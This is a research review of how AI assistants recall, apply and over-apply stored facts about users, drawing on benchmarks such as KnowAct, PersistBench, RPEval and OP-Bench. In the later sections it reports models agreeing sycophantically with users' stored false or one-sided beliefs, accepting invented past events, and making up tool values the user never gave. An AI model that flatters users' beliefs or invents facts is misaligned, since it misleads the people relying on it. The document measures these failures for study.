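User context rarely contradicts anything the model learned in training, because training documents include facts like Einstein's year of birth but not whether this particular user can eat peanuts. A personal fact usually competes with a default, such as standard advice, the product most customers buy, or a stereotype of the user's group.

One of Yamin and colleagues' conditions comes close to this situation. They told the models that excessive rain causes someone named Timmy to eat vegetables, then asked whether excessive rain improves Timmy's health. Training text is unlikely to contradict the claim about Timmy, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered only 60% to 75% of such questions correctly. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the models have a weak expectation that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables, which was apparently enough to cause many errors.

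Such defaults work worst for people who differ from the typical user. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PersonaMem-v2* with 1,000 invented users who revealed their preferences indirectly, for example in an email they wanted polished. To classify each preference, the researchers showed a model only that preference and asked what kind of person would hold it. They labeled the preference stereotypical if the guess resembled the user, and anti-stereotypical if it pointed to the opposite kind of person.

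Across six OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version of the test. Cutting the prompt from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing unrelated conversations did not noticeably improve the results, so the models' main difficulty was probably interpreting the evidence rather than finding it.

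The 48.9% may also overstate how often the models used the evidence. Jiang and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the conversation history, but the history can reveal the user's age, job or nationality. A model that relied on those cues and ignored the stated details would still get many stereotypical preferences right. Anti-stereotypical preferences are a better test of whether a model used the individual's own facts, because a model relying on those cues would get them wrong.

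An explicit statement doesn't always override what the model has inferred about the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote conversations containing stereotypical cues and examined both the models' answers and their internal representations of the user. The models inferred the user's demographic group from the cues, and for several groups this inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. The researchers could largely correct it by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an attribute from the model's internal values. They used the probe to steer those values towards the stated identity. Only developers with access to the model's internals can use this method.

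Evidence that a user is unusual does reduce a model's guessing somewhat. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured over-inference, in which a model attributes traits to a user from a stereotype or simply makes them up. Across 12 models, the rate was 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and every model had a lower rate for the second group. Still, 37.0% is high, and most of those over-inferences were made up rather than based on stereotypes.

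Some inserted facts strengthen the default they are supposed to correct. Adding "aged 68" to a prompt gives the model a true fact about the user, but also brings in what the model associates with people of that age. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that a demographic profile raised the average alignment score of five out of seven models, by up to 0.27, but only by making the answers for people in the same group more alike. With GPT-5.1, the answers for two age groups tended to differ more the further apart the groups were in age. Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping, and helped most where the stereotyping was worst. An assistant would therefore do better to store that a user plays online shooting games every evening than only the user's age. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini acted on stereotypical preferences more often than on anti-stereotypical ones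 when it read the whole history, but that the pattern reversed when a memory system supplied the facts.

### Amplifying the difference that context makes

One way to help a stored fact against a strong default is to change how the software selects each word. Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed such a method, context-aware decoding, in 2023. At every step, the software runs the model once with the context and once without it, then combines the results:

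p′(y) ∝ p(y | q, c) × [p(y | q, c) / p(y | q)]^α

In this formula, y is a possible next token, and α sets how strongly to amplify the effect of the context. The symbol ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The ratio in brackets is the comparison Qin and colleagues used to score old messages, applied here to one token at a time.

Suppose that pad thai and green curry are the only options and that each is a single token. Without the allergy in the prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the allergy, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so pad thai is still ahead. If α is 1, pad thai gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and curry gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the model will probably suggest curry.

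The method needs no training, and Shi and colleagues found it especially effective where a passage contradicted what the model had learned. However, it roughly doubles the computation per token and requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer in full. It also amplifies whatever the context changes, including errors such as an outdated allergy in the prompt.

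Later versions, such as AdaCAD, balance the two sources more finely. But Yamin and colleagues point out that such methods were generally not designed for questions where the model has to accept one new premise and combine it with the rest of its knowledge, as personal advice often requires. The allergy is in the prompt, but the model learned in training that pad thai usually contains peanuts, so it could not connect the two if it relied on the prompt alone.

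### Training models to rely on the prompt

Developers can also train a model to look for evidence in its prompt before it answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, call their version CARE. They first fine-tuned models on 7,739 worked examples in which the reasoning quoted the relevant sentences from the prompt between special markers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

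R = 0.7 R_acc + 0.1 R_fmt + 0.2 R_ret

R_acc measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, and R_fmt checks that the reply has the right format. R_ret rewards the model for quoting something between the markers, as long as every quotation appears in the prompt. This check is automatic, so nobody has to label which sentences are relevant.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on questions about altered Wikipedia passages, counting the answer in the passage as correct. On a 100-point scale of word overlap, CARE raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 48.1 to 61.8, Qwen2.5-7B's from 58.4 to 64.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 64.4 to 67.8. The gain was smallest for the largest model, which already followed the passages best.

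Rewarding quotation seems to have contributed to the gain. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.6 with the quotation reward and 57.3 without it, slightly below the untrained model. The rest of the gain came from adding longer and harder questions during training. CARE also helped on ordinary passages, where Llama's average rose from 44.5 to 59.8, so the models did not simply learn to accept false statements.

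For user context, the quotation reward, R_ret, would be the same whether a model quoted "Loves Bangkok and wants to go back" or the allergy. CARE's accuracy score corrects for this by comparing the model's response with a reference answer, but a request for dinner ideas has no reference answer.

Another approach is to train on large numbers of altered facts. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 examples made from two existing sets of questions and passages. The software finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a list of 76,953. In one passage, "Kiyomori" replaces Bernadette Soubirous as the person who saw the Virgin Mary at Lourdes in 1858, and the model should answer "Kiyomori".

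If the passage named Bernadette, a correct answer could come from either the passage or the model's training. The alteration is meant to remove this ambiguity. But Ju and colleagues have not trained or tested a model on the data, so its benefit is unknown. Some of the altered passages are also implausible, such as one that places Amritsar in Illinois. A model trained on such passages might learn to follow the text only when it looks this odd, or to repeat any statement, however absurd.

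### When the inserted fact is wrong

In these altered-fact examples, the correct answer is always the one in the text, so a model can get a perfect score by following it every time. If the model treats its memory store the same way, it will repeat any stale or false entry. Such entries are common enough to matter, because memory software records single requests as lasting traits and can attribute other people's preferences to the user. In PersonaMem-v2, accuracy was only 17.5% when models had to distinguish someone else's preference from the user's, compared with 42.1% for the user's own preferences. Accuracy was also somewhat lower for preferences that had changed (35.4%) than for stable ones (40.1%), although results for changed preferences varied widely.

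Yamin and colleagues show how training can teach a model to follow a premise even when it is irrelevant. They taught a small model an artificial set of facts, then fine-tuned it on questions with an altered premise. In a third of the examples, the premise was irrelevant, as when someone supposes that New York is in Canada and then asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The model soon learned to repeat whatever the premise named, in this case "Canada", and it never did well on the irrelevant cases. When the researchers mixed such examples into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. Among larger models, fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's handling of irrelevant statements but made Llama-3.1-8B's worse.

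Training a model only on perfect evidence can also prepare it poorly for real use. Ponkshe and colleagues trained one small model on search results that always contained the needed fact. It came to rely more on the supplied text, but with real search results it answered 9.7% of open-domain questions, compared with 12.2% for a model trained on ordinary results. By analogy, developers who want a model to handle a real memory store should probably train it on one that includes irrelevant and outdated entries.

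In these studies, whether a model should trust a statement depends mostly on whether it is relevant to the question. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested questions with false premises, which a model should reject. After fine-tuning, QueryLM handled only 2% to 3% of them correctly and the ordinary models about 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither the relevance tests nor the false-premise questions cover a stored fact that is relevant but false. "Is allergic to peanuts" looks the same in the prompt whether the user said it last week or the software misread an email about a colleague. The model can judge such an entry only if the prompt also includes details such as its date and whether the user stated it or the software inferred it.

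The current request is another source of evidence. Suppose the memory store describes the user as vegetarian and the user asks for a beef stew recipe. The assistant should give the recipe, because the request is newer than the stored entry and the user wrote it for this reply. But the request doesn't prove that the entry is false, since the user may be cooking for a guest. The assistant should leave the entry in place unless the user confirms that their diet has changed.

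An allergy calls for more caution. If a user with a stored peanut allergy asks for pad thai with extra peanuts, the assistant can give the recipe and mention the allergy in one sentence. If the stored entry is wrong, the user reads one unnecessary sentence and can correct the entry, but omitting the reminder when the entry is right could lead to a serious allergic reaction.

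## Facts the model can recall but does not act on

When asked, an assistant may correctly recall that a user is allergic to peanuts, then suggest pad thai with peanuts. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to test the same stored fact twice, once by asking for it and once by setting a task that depends on it. Feng and colleagues did this for 16 systems with a benchmark named KnowAct. Four of the systems were models that read the user's whole history. The other 12 were retrieval and memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write the replies.

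### Two tests for each preference

KnowAct has 50 invented users with 20 "preferences" each, which include tastes, health conditions and feelings. For example, one user loves kaiseki, a Japanese meal of many small courses, another has a pollen allergy, and a third feels out of place on returning to Bhutan after long stays in Europe. The memory systems received about 80 short conversations per user, one at a time, 20 of which contained the tested preferences.

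Each preference comes in three versions. In the explicit version, the user tells the assistant about their hay fever. In the incidental version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user never names the allergy but describes watery eyes on windy days near blossom and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy.

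In the "know" test, the prompt was a direct question about the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the "act" test, the prompt was a task, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, with no mention of pollen. The two tests ran in separate sessions so that one couldn't prompt the other. GPT-5 graded both. For the act test, it compared the reply with one the same model had written without memory, and passed the reply only if it took the preference into account in a way the other did not.

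Each preference therefore has four possible outcomes. Here are invented results for 100 preferences:

| | Acts on it | Does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls it | 48 | 32 |
| Does not recall it | 4 | 16 |

The utilisation rate is the share of recalled preferences that the system also acts on:

U = N(recalled, acted on) / [N(recalled, acted on) + N(recalled, not acted on)]

In this example the utilisation rate is 48 / (48 + 32) = 60%. Dividing the 52 passed act tests by the 80 passed know tests would give 65%, which is too high because it counts four replies that passed the act test although the system could not recall the preference. The utilisation rate should be reported with the recall figure because it leaves out everything the system failed to recall. A system that recalled only ten preferences and acted on nine would score 90% and still be nearly useless.

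### How much the systems used

The table shows results for the four models that read the whole history and for Mem0, the best of the 12 retrieval and memory systems. The last column averages the explicit, incidental and inferential versions.

| System | Explicit preferences recalled | Share of those acted on | Average utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 37.9% | 32.1% |
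| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 99.3% | 82.2% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 72.1% | 54.6% |

Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall. Adding Mem0 brought GPT-4o-mini close to the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Flash. Mem0 also improved recall, but by less, from an average of 35% to 60%. Feng and colleagues conclude that a memory system helps partly by presenting facts in a form the model can act on.

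A shorter prompt probably explains some of the gain, since the full history was around 30,000 tokens and PrefEval had already shown that models of that generation follow preferences badly in long conversations. Another of the 12 systems helps to roughly separate the effect of prompt length from that of extracting facts. It searched the old conversations with text-embedding-3-large and gave GPT-4o-mini the ten best matches, about 3,500 tokens of unedited chat. Its utilisation rate was 31.8%, about twice that of GPT-4o-mini with the whole history but well below Mem0's. So extracting short facts seems to have helped beyond shortening the prompt, although short facts are also easier for a search to find.

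All but one of the 16 systems had the most trouble recalling incidental preferences. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 80.4% of the inferential ones but only 49.0% of the incidental ones. Although a reader has to work out an inferential preference from clues, the whole conversation is about those clues, such as sneezing and tablets. The email about meeting a friend mentions the incidental preference only in passing. Some preferences are never recalled, and others are recalled but not acted on. With Mem0, the assistant both recalled and acted on 704 of the 1,000 explicit preferences, but only 141 of the incidental ones.

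### Health and emotional facts

Facts about health and emotional life had the lowest utilisation rates on average. Mem0's rates were 44.8% for health and 37.9% for emotional preferences, compared with 55% to 64% for the other three types. The systems had no special difficulty recalling emotional facts. Feng and colleagues suggest that health and emotional facts take more reasoning to apply. A restaurant suggestion can match a favourite cuisine, but stress at work should change how an assistant words its productivity advice, and a pollen allergy should change where it suggests a picnic.

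Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the opposite pattern. Its utilisation rates were highest for health (71.3%) and emotional preferences (71.2%), and lowest for neutral ones such as enjoying a quiet cup of tea in the morning (57.1%). The low utilisation of health facts therefore seems to come mostly from the small model behind the memory systems. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet had trouble recalling health facts that a user mentioned only in passing, as with the sneezing in the email. It could recall them 21.6% of the time, far less often than hobbies.

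### Tracing 722 failures

Across the three versions, Mem0 had 722 cases in which the assistant recalled a preference but did not act on it. To find the cause, Feng and colleagues reran these cases in oracle conditions, in which the experimenter gives the model the right information so that retrieval can't fail.

Each failed case was first rerun with the original conversation in the prompt. If the reply now passed, the case counted as a retrieval failure. If it still failed, the model was given the bare preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the reply then passed, the case counted as a comprehension failure, and if not, as an application failure.

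| Cause of failure | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Number of cases | 273 | 168 | 281 | 722 |

Retrieval was the largest cause of failure when users had stated the preference outright, and comprehension was the largest when they had not. Some of this difference comes from the method. A conversation that states the preference outright contains a sentence much like the bare preference, so a model that can use one can usually use the other, and few cases count as comprehension failures.

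The comprehension figure probably also overstates how often Mem0 fails at comprehension. In all 722 cases, Mem0 had stored the preference well enough to recall it. For example, it might have extracted "has a pollen allergy" from the email but missed that entry when searching for picnic ideas. If GPT-4o-mini then overlooked the sneezing when rerun with the whole conversation about the email, and succeeded only when given the bare preference, the method would count Mem0's retrieval error as a comprehension failure. A log of what Mem0 had put in each prompt would show how many cases were like this.

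Combining the first two categories is safer. In 605 of the 722 cases (84%), the reply passed once the prompt contained the preference in a usable form. The other 117 cases, the application failures, are about 6% of the 1,809 preferences that Mem0 recalled across the three versions. So even this small model rarely failed to apply a preference that it could recall and that the prompt stated plainly, although Feng and colleagues did not rerun the cases that had passed the first time.

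The remaining failures may reflect strong defaults in the model. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests personal agents on preferences about how they should work with a user. It found that giving an agent the right preference did not override its default behavior. The agents were better at adjusting the wording of a reply than at changing what they did, such as whether they asked the user before acting.

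### How well the result holds up

The users and their conversations are invented. GPT-5 wrote many of the conversations and all the test questions, and it also graded the answers. The histories are tidier than real ones because each tested preference appears in exactly one conversation, and the researchers removed any later conversation in which the user changed it or asked the assistant to forget it. Feng and colleagues therefore expect the gap between recalling a preference and acting on it to be wider in real use.

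Giving all 12 retrieval and memory systems the same model, GPT-4o-mini, made them comparable, but it also means that their utilisation rates reflect how well a weak model uses what it receives. Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 82% of the explicit preferences it recalled, four times GPT-4o-mini's rate on the same histories, and stronger models have appeared since.

GPT-5 was told which reply came from the system with memory, which could have biased the act score. When Feng and colleagues withheld this information on 200 cases, GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 95% of them, and the changes went equally in both directions. Verdicts from a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also mostly matched GPT-5's. The paper gives two different figures for their agreement on the act test, 0.88 and 0.81, both high on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

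Two other errors are harder to rule out. The first is that some replies pass by luck. Zep, one of the memory systems, recalled only about 2% of the incidental and inferential preferences, but its replies passed the act test on about 11% of them. If replies with Mem0 passed at the same rate when they did not use the preference, Mem0's real utilisation rate would be about 49%, not 54.6%. The second is that a good reply can fail. If GPT-4o-mini suggests a green curry without any memory and suggests it again when the peanut allergy is in the prompt, the second reply fails because it is no better than the first, even though it is safe for the user.

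An answer can fail the act test and still be good. In one task, a user who values quiet mornings with tea asks for a gift under $40 that would make their mornings nicer. Suggesting a reading lamp would fail, but the user might be delighted with it. Such a failure matters much more when the stored fact is an allergy.

### Newer models and real conversations

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on real conversations from 50 Chinese group chats in which people had been using an AI assistant. In one chat, nine people planning a trip agree to leave on May 1 and then move the date to April 30. Later someone asks the assistant to post a reminder about booking tickets, and a good reply has to use the new date.

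The researchers found 497 facts that were needed both to answer a direct question and to respond to a request for help in the same group. Four models that read the full chat history, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, recalled 47% to 70% of these facts and used 73% to 85% of those they recalled. EverMemOS, the memory system with the best recall in the study, recalled 66% of the facts but used only 65% of those it recalled. The gap that Feng and colleagues found is therefore not just a product of invented users or a 2024 model, although it is smaller for newer models that read the full history.

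Hu and colleagues also checked whether each unused fact had reached the prompt, a more direct test than the oracle reruns. Across six memory systems, 36% of the unused facts had not reached the prompt, and the other 64% were in the prompt but missing from the reply. The 64% is an upper estimate because the judge tended to overlook facts that a reply had paraphrased. Hu and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would lower the number of present but unused facts by about a seventh.

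In the tests by Li and colleagues, by contrast, retrieval caused most of the loss because the requests did not resemble the stored facts. In one test, a user with a nut allergy asked for macarons. When group members ask for a reminder about their trip, they use many of the same words as in the messages they planned it in, so a search is more likely to find those messages. How much of the loss comes from retrieval therefore depends a lot on the requests in the test, and KnowAct's 30.7% shouldn't be read as a general rate.

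### When the reply is an action

Grading is simpler when the assistant has to call a software tool. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 requests that require a model to call a tool, such as one that books flights, with values that appear only in earlier conversations. A user might write "book that flight" without repeating the city or the date. The researchers kept a request only if another model failed to work out the right call without the history. The score compares the model's values with the correct ones, so no judge has to decide whether a reply seems personal.

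On a 100-point scale, the models scored 10.0 without retrieval, 30.7 with the best ordinary search, and 53.8 when Shen and colleagues gave them exactly the right memories. Perfect retrieval added 23 points over ordinary search but left the models 46 points short of a full score. Using the memories was therefore at least as large a problem for these models as retrieving them, although Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

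Many of the remaining errors were invented or damaged values rather than ignored preferences. Models had the most trouble with values the user had never specified. They should have kept the tool's default setting, but they often made up something plausible, sometimes based on unrelated parts of the history. They also cut off long values, such as web addresses, or changed characters in them.

In the better memory systems, a larger share of errors involved facts that were retrieved but not used. This is partly because these systems made fewer retrieval errors, so other errors made up more of the total. Failing to retrieve the fact was still the most common error, even in the strongest systems. All the models tested were from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, so the scores are probably low by current standards.

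### Training a model to write useful memories

PersonaMem-v2, the benchmark from which KnowAct takes its users, has no recall test. It measures only whether the answer suits the user, so a wrong answer can't show whether the model had missed the preference or failed to apply it. Its main contribution here is a training method. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to keep a written memory of each user. The model reads the history in pieces of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites the memory after each one:

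Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here Cᵢ is the next piece of the history, Mᵢ₋₁ is the old memory and Mᵢ is the new one, which can't exceed 2,048 tokens. The model updates the memory without access to the question the user will ask later. After the last piece, it answers a question using only the memory. Training rewards both the answer and the memory updates that led to it, so over many examples the model learns to write down what turns out to be useful.

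With this memory, the small model answered 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 60.7% of its free-form answers reflected the user's preference. GPT-5, which read the whole history, scored about 46% on both. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on 18,000 similar questions about other users. A version of the small model that had the same kind of training but read the whole history scored 53.8% and 56.0%, so most of the improvement came from training and a smaller part from the memory.

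One of these memories describes a user who enjoys photography in shaded parks in spring while "avoiding grassy or flower-heavy areas" because of a pollen allergy. For someone planning a picnic, this is more useful than "has a pollen allergy" because it already links the allergy to places to avoid. Jiang and colleagues did not test the effect of that wording alone. Their successor benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), covers a wider range of tasks, including actions across several platforms, and the best agents solve only slightly more than half of it.

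### Restating a fact as its consequence

The same idea can work without training if the software turns a stored fact into an instruction for the task before the model answers. When a user asks for Thai food, "User is allergic to peanuts" might become "Leave out peanuts and peanut sauce, and suggest only dishes that work without them."

Some designs work out how a fact might matter before the user asks anything. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that rewrites the user's profile between conversations to include standing constraints and instructions on how to act. *ProMemAgent* (2026) has a language model attach cues to each fact, describing future situations in which it may matter. A peanut allergy could have the cue "the user asks for a recipe or a restaurant", which resembles a request for a Thai dish much more closely than the allergy itself does. Predicting these situations is difficult,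 and a model might not think of cosmetics made with peanut oil.

Other designs rewrite the memory only when a request arrives. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a system that does this for every request. For a shopping task, it lists explicit choices and constraints such as products, quantities and delivery addresses. It also marks whether a statement is a lasting preference, a one-off instruction or something the user has withdrawn. If a user orders oat milk for a single delivery, the record keeps the exact quantity, but the order doesn't affect later ones. Rewriting at this point avoids guessing what the user will ask, but it adds computation to every request.

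Hu and colleagues tested a similar repair, which they call Assistance Constraint Binding. A language model works out whom each retrieved fact concerns, whether it is still current and whether it applies to the request. It then gives the answering model the applicable facts as conditions the reply must meet. The researchers compared this with a repair to retrieval that follows connections between the retrieved memories to find related ones the search missed. Gains are measured in points on a 100-point score for how well the assistant helped the group.

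| Memory system | Unused facts that never reached the prompt | Gain from better retrieval | Gain from stating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 74% | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| xMemory | 22% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| EverMemOS | 14% | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The results match the diagnosis. LightMem mostly failed to deliver the facts, and better retrieval helped it most. The other two systems usually delivered the facts and gained more from having them restated. All the gains were modest. Adding conditions raised EverMemOS's score from 24.7 to 27.9, compared with 43.1 for GPT-5.6 reading the full chat history.

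Restating may also be unnecessary when a capable model receives a clear fact. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the 125 requests that included the macarons. For each request, a model scored all 241 stored exchanges on whether they contained information needed for the answer, even if it was only indirectly relevant. The model ranked the right exchange first in 84.8% of cases, for less than one cent per request. GPT-5-mini then received the five top-ranked exchanges in their original wording, with no instructions drawn from them, and applied the needed fact in 76.0% of tasks. It scored 84.0% when given the fact directly, so restating the facts could have added little.

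A fact restated as an instruction can also be too narrow. If a user has a pollen allergy, "Avoid grassy areas" helps the model plan a picnic, but gives it no reason to be careful when the user asks which flowers to put in the bedroom. Storing the allergy with the instruction lets the model work out what else the allergy affects, and lets the user correct the original fact if it is wrong.

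## Facts used where they do not belong

Most questions depend on few or none of the facts an assistant has stored about its user. Someone with a peanut allergy may ask for help with a cover letter, a spreadsheet formula and a message to a landlord before asking about dinner. The first three replies should leave the allergy out, because mentioning it could only make them worse.

Small error rates add up because a profile contains many facts. Suppose it holds ten, only one of which is relevant to the question, and the model lets each of the other nine affect the reply 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, at least one irrelevant fact affects 61% of replies (1 − 0.9⁹). Suppose the developer then adds an instruction to take the user's preferences into account, which raises the use of the relevant fact from 60% to 95% but doubles the rate for each irrelevant fact to 20%. At least one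 irrelevant fact would then affect 87% of replies. A test like PrefEval, in which a stored preference applies to every question, would record only the improvement.

### How PersistBench tests for both errors

Pulipaka and colleagues designed PersistBench to catch overuse of stored facts without rewarding models that ignore them all. Each of its 500 cases pairs a question with a short list of stored facts about the user. In 200 cases, the test is whether facts from one area of life leak into another, such as facts about the user's schooldays into an answer about health. Another 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, or agreement with the user's stored beliefs, by pairing a neutral question with a strong or false belief. The last 100 questions need at least one of the stored facts.

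In the leakage cases, the fact is related to the question but does not belong in the answer. One user, who nearly drowned while scuba diving and now fears deep water, asks for visually stunning documentaries about deep-sea exploration. Models warned this user about the phobia. Another user asks a philosophical question about when a social safety net starts to encourage dependency, and models brought up the user's brother, who keeps borrowing rent money.

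In one sycophancy case, a lead software engineer who considers daily stand-up meetings micromanagement asks what to include in a proposal for a team's workflow. Models endorsed this view without giving a balanced account of such meetings. The judge's instructions allow a stored preference to change a reply's style or format, but not its facts or moral judgements. That line is hard to draw here, because the engineer might reasonably want a proposal that reflects their experience. It is easier to draw when an author who believes that the positions of the planets determine whether couples are compatible asks about signs of conflict between partners.

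Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that models handle badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question and a list of facts, three other models answered, and a judge model scored the replies. The software then kept varying the cases that produced the worst replies. After a further check on other models, people removed any case that seemed unnatural. Of 875 leakage candidates, 204 remained. In a comparison using five models, cases that had passed the further check caused leakage 15 percentage points more often than unfiltered ones. The results therefore show how models handle difficult cases, not how often leakage happens in everyday use.

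The scoring is also strict. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and a case counted as a failure if any reply failed. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. With a single reply per case, the medians were 28% and 87%. Each model answered the questions that needed stored facts once, and a reply failed if it used only some of the relevant facts. The median failure rate for these questions was 16.5%.

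### Results for 18 models

The table gives failure rates for seven of the models. In each of the middle columns, the first number is for a single reply and the second is for any of three replies.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Helpful facts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% / 4% | 36% / 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% / 13% | 69.5% / 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% / 18% | 76% / 87.5% | 2% |
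| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% / 59% | 84.5% / 96% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% / 59.5% | 95.5% / 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% / 86% | 99% / 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 76% / 91% | 96% / 100% | 12% |

Under-use and over-use are partly separate errors. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick both missed helpful facts in more than half the cases, but Llama 4 Maverick had over four times as much leakage as GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost never missed a helpful fact, yet their leakage rates were 18% and 59.5%. Across all 18 models, the correlation between missed helpful facts and leakage was −0.38. One would expect a negative correlation if models that use facts readily also misuse them, but with so few models this one could be due to chance. Leakage correlated much more strongly with sycophancy, at 0.76.

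To check that the stored facts caused the failures, Pulipaka and colleagues replaced them with facts from other cases. Sycophancy fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%, and leakage fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. With no stored facts, models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases. Some of these failures may be scoring errors, because the judge could see the user's beliefs and may have marked a reply as agreeing with a belief the model was never given.

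The judge was also stricter than people about leakage. An annotator rescored 52 replies and accepted about a third of those the judge had failed. The judge's ranking of models is more dependable, since it closely matched the preferences of six people who compared eight of the models.

Both kinds of over-use stayed about as common when the question came at the end of a short conversation. Under-use became more common when the conversation led naturally up to the question. For example, GPT-5.2's failure rate on cases that needed a stored fact rose from 26% to 46%. Related remarks in the conversation may have made the model less likely to use the stored facts.

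The best models failed only 2% to 5% of the helpful cases in PersistBench, whereas the best system in KnowAct did not act on about a third of the preferences it could recall. The gap probably exists mostly because PersistBench gives models about ten plain statements to read, while KnowAct gives them a long history of conversations. A capable model with a short list of plain facts rarely overlooks a useful one, so its main difficulty is leaving out the ones that don't help.

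### Why stricter filtering loses useful facts

Developers could try to prevent overuse by keeping irrelevant facts out of the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this with five models, inserting only facts whose cosine similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 reduced leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the model missed a helpful fact rose from 20% to 97%.

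Intermediate thresholds have the same problem. Using a threshold of 0.5 and a partly different set of models, Hannoon and colleagues found that leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, while missed helpful facts rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. The fear of deep water would probably score higher for a question about deep-sea films than a nut allergy would for a request for macarons.

A small language model worked better as the filter. It classified each stored fact as relevant or irrelevant to the question, which reduced leakage from 50% to 31% and raised missed helpful facts only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed. The engineer's opinion of stand-up meetings is relevant to a proposal about a team's workflow, so a relevance filter can reasonably keep it. The error occurs later, when the assistant treats the opinion as established fact.

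### Deciding how much a preference should count

RPEval, the benchmark introduced in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, requires models to decide how a stored preference should affect the reply. "Ignore" means it should have no effect. "Support" means the reply should include suggestions based on the preference alongside general ones, and "dominate" means the preference should determine the whole reply. Suppose a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. A similarity search would probably retrieve the preference because it is about music, but following it would keep the user awake.

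The table shows how often people and models chose the right label when there was only one preference.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

GPT-5 wrongly gave the preference some role in 88% of the "ignore" cases. When there were several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time. The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but four models are too few to establish this, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score.

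In *PairPref*'s multiple-choice test, by contrast, seven of eight models could identify whether a preference applied. RPEval's middle option, "support", may explain some of the difference. A model that would reject a preference in a yes-or-no choice can select "support" when the preference is on the same subject as the question.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 questions for 20 users. The questions test for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and repetition of the same facts across answers. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop was inevitable, since a model without stored facts can't bring them up. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a plain search, and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. The systems retrieved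 entries even for these questions, and on average the models gave each token of retrieved memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

Memory also made some models more likely to accept false claims about the past. In 200 cases, the user referred to something that was not in the memory store, and the model should have pointed this out. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. The model apparently treated the memories it had of the user as evidence that the missing ones were real too.

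### Omissions the user can't see

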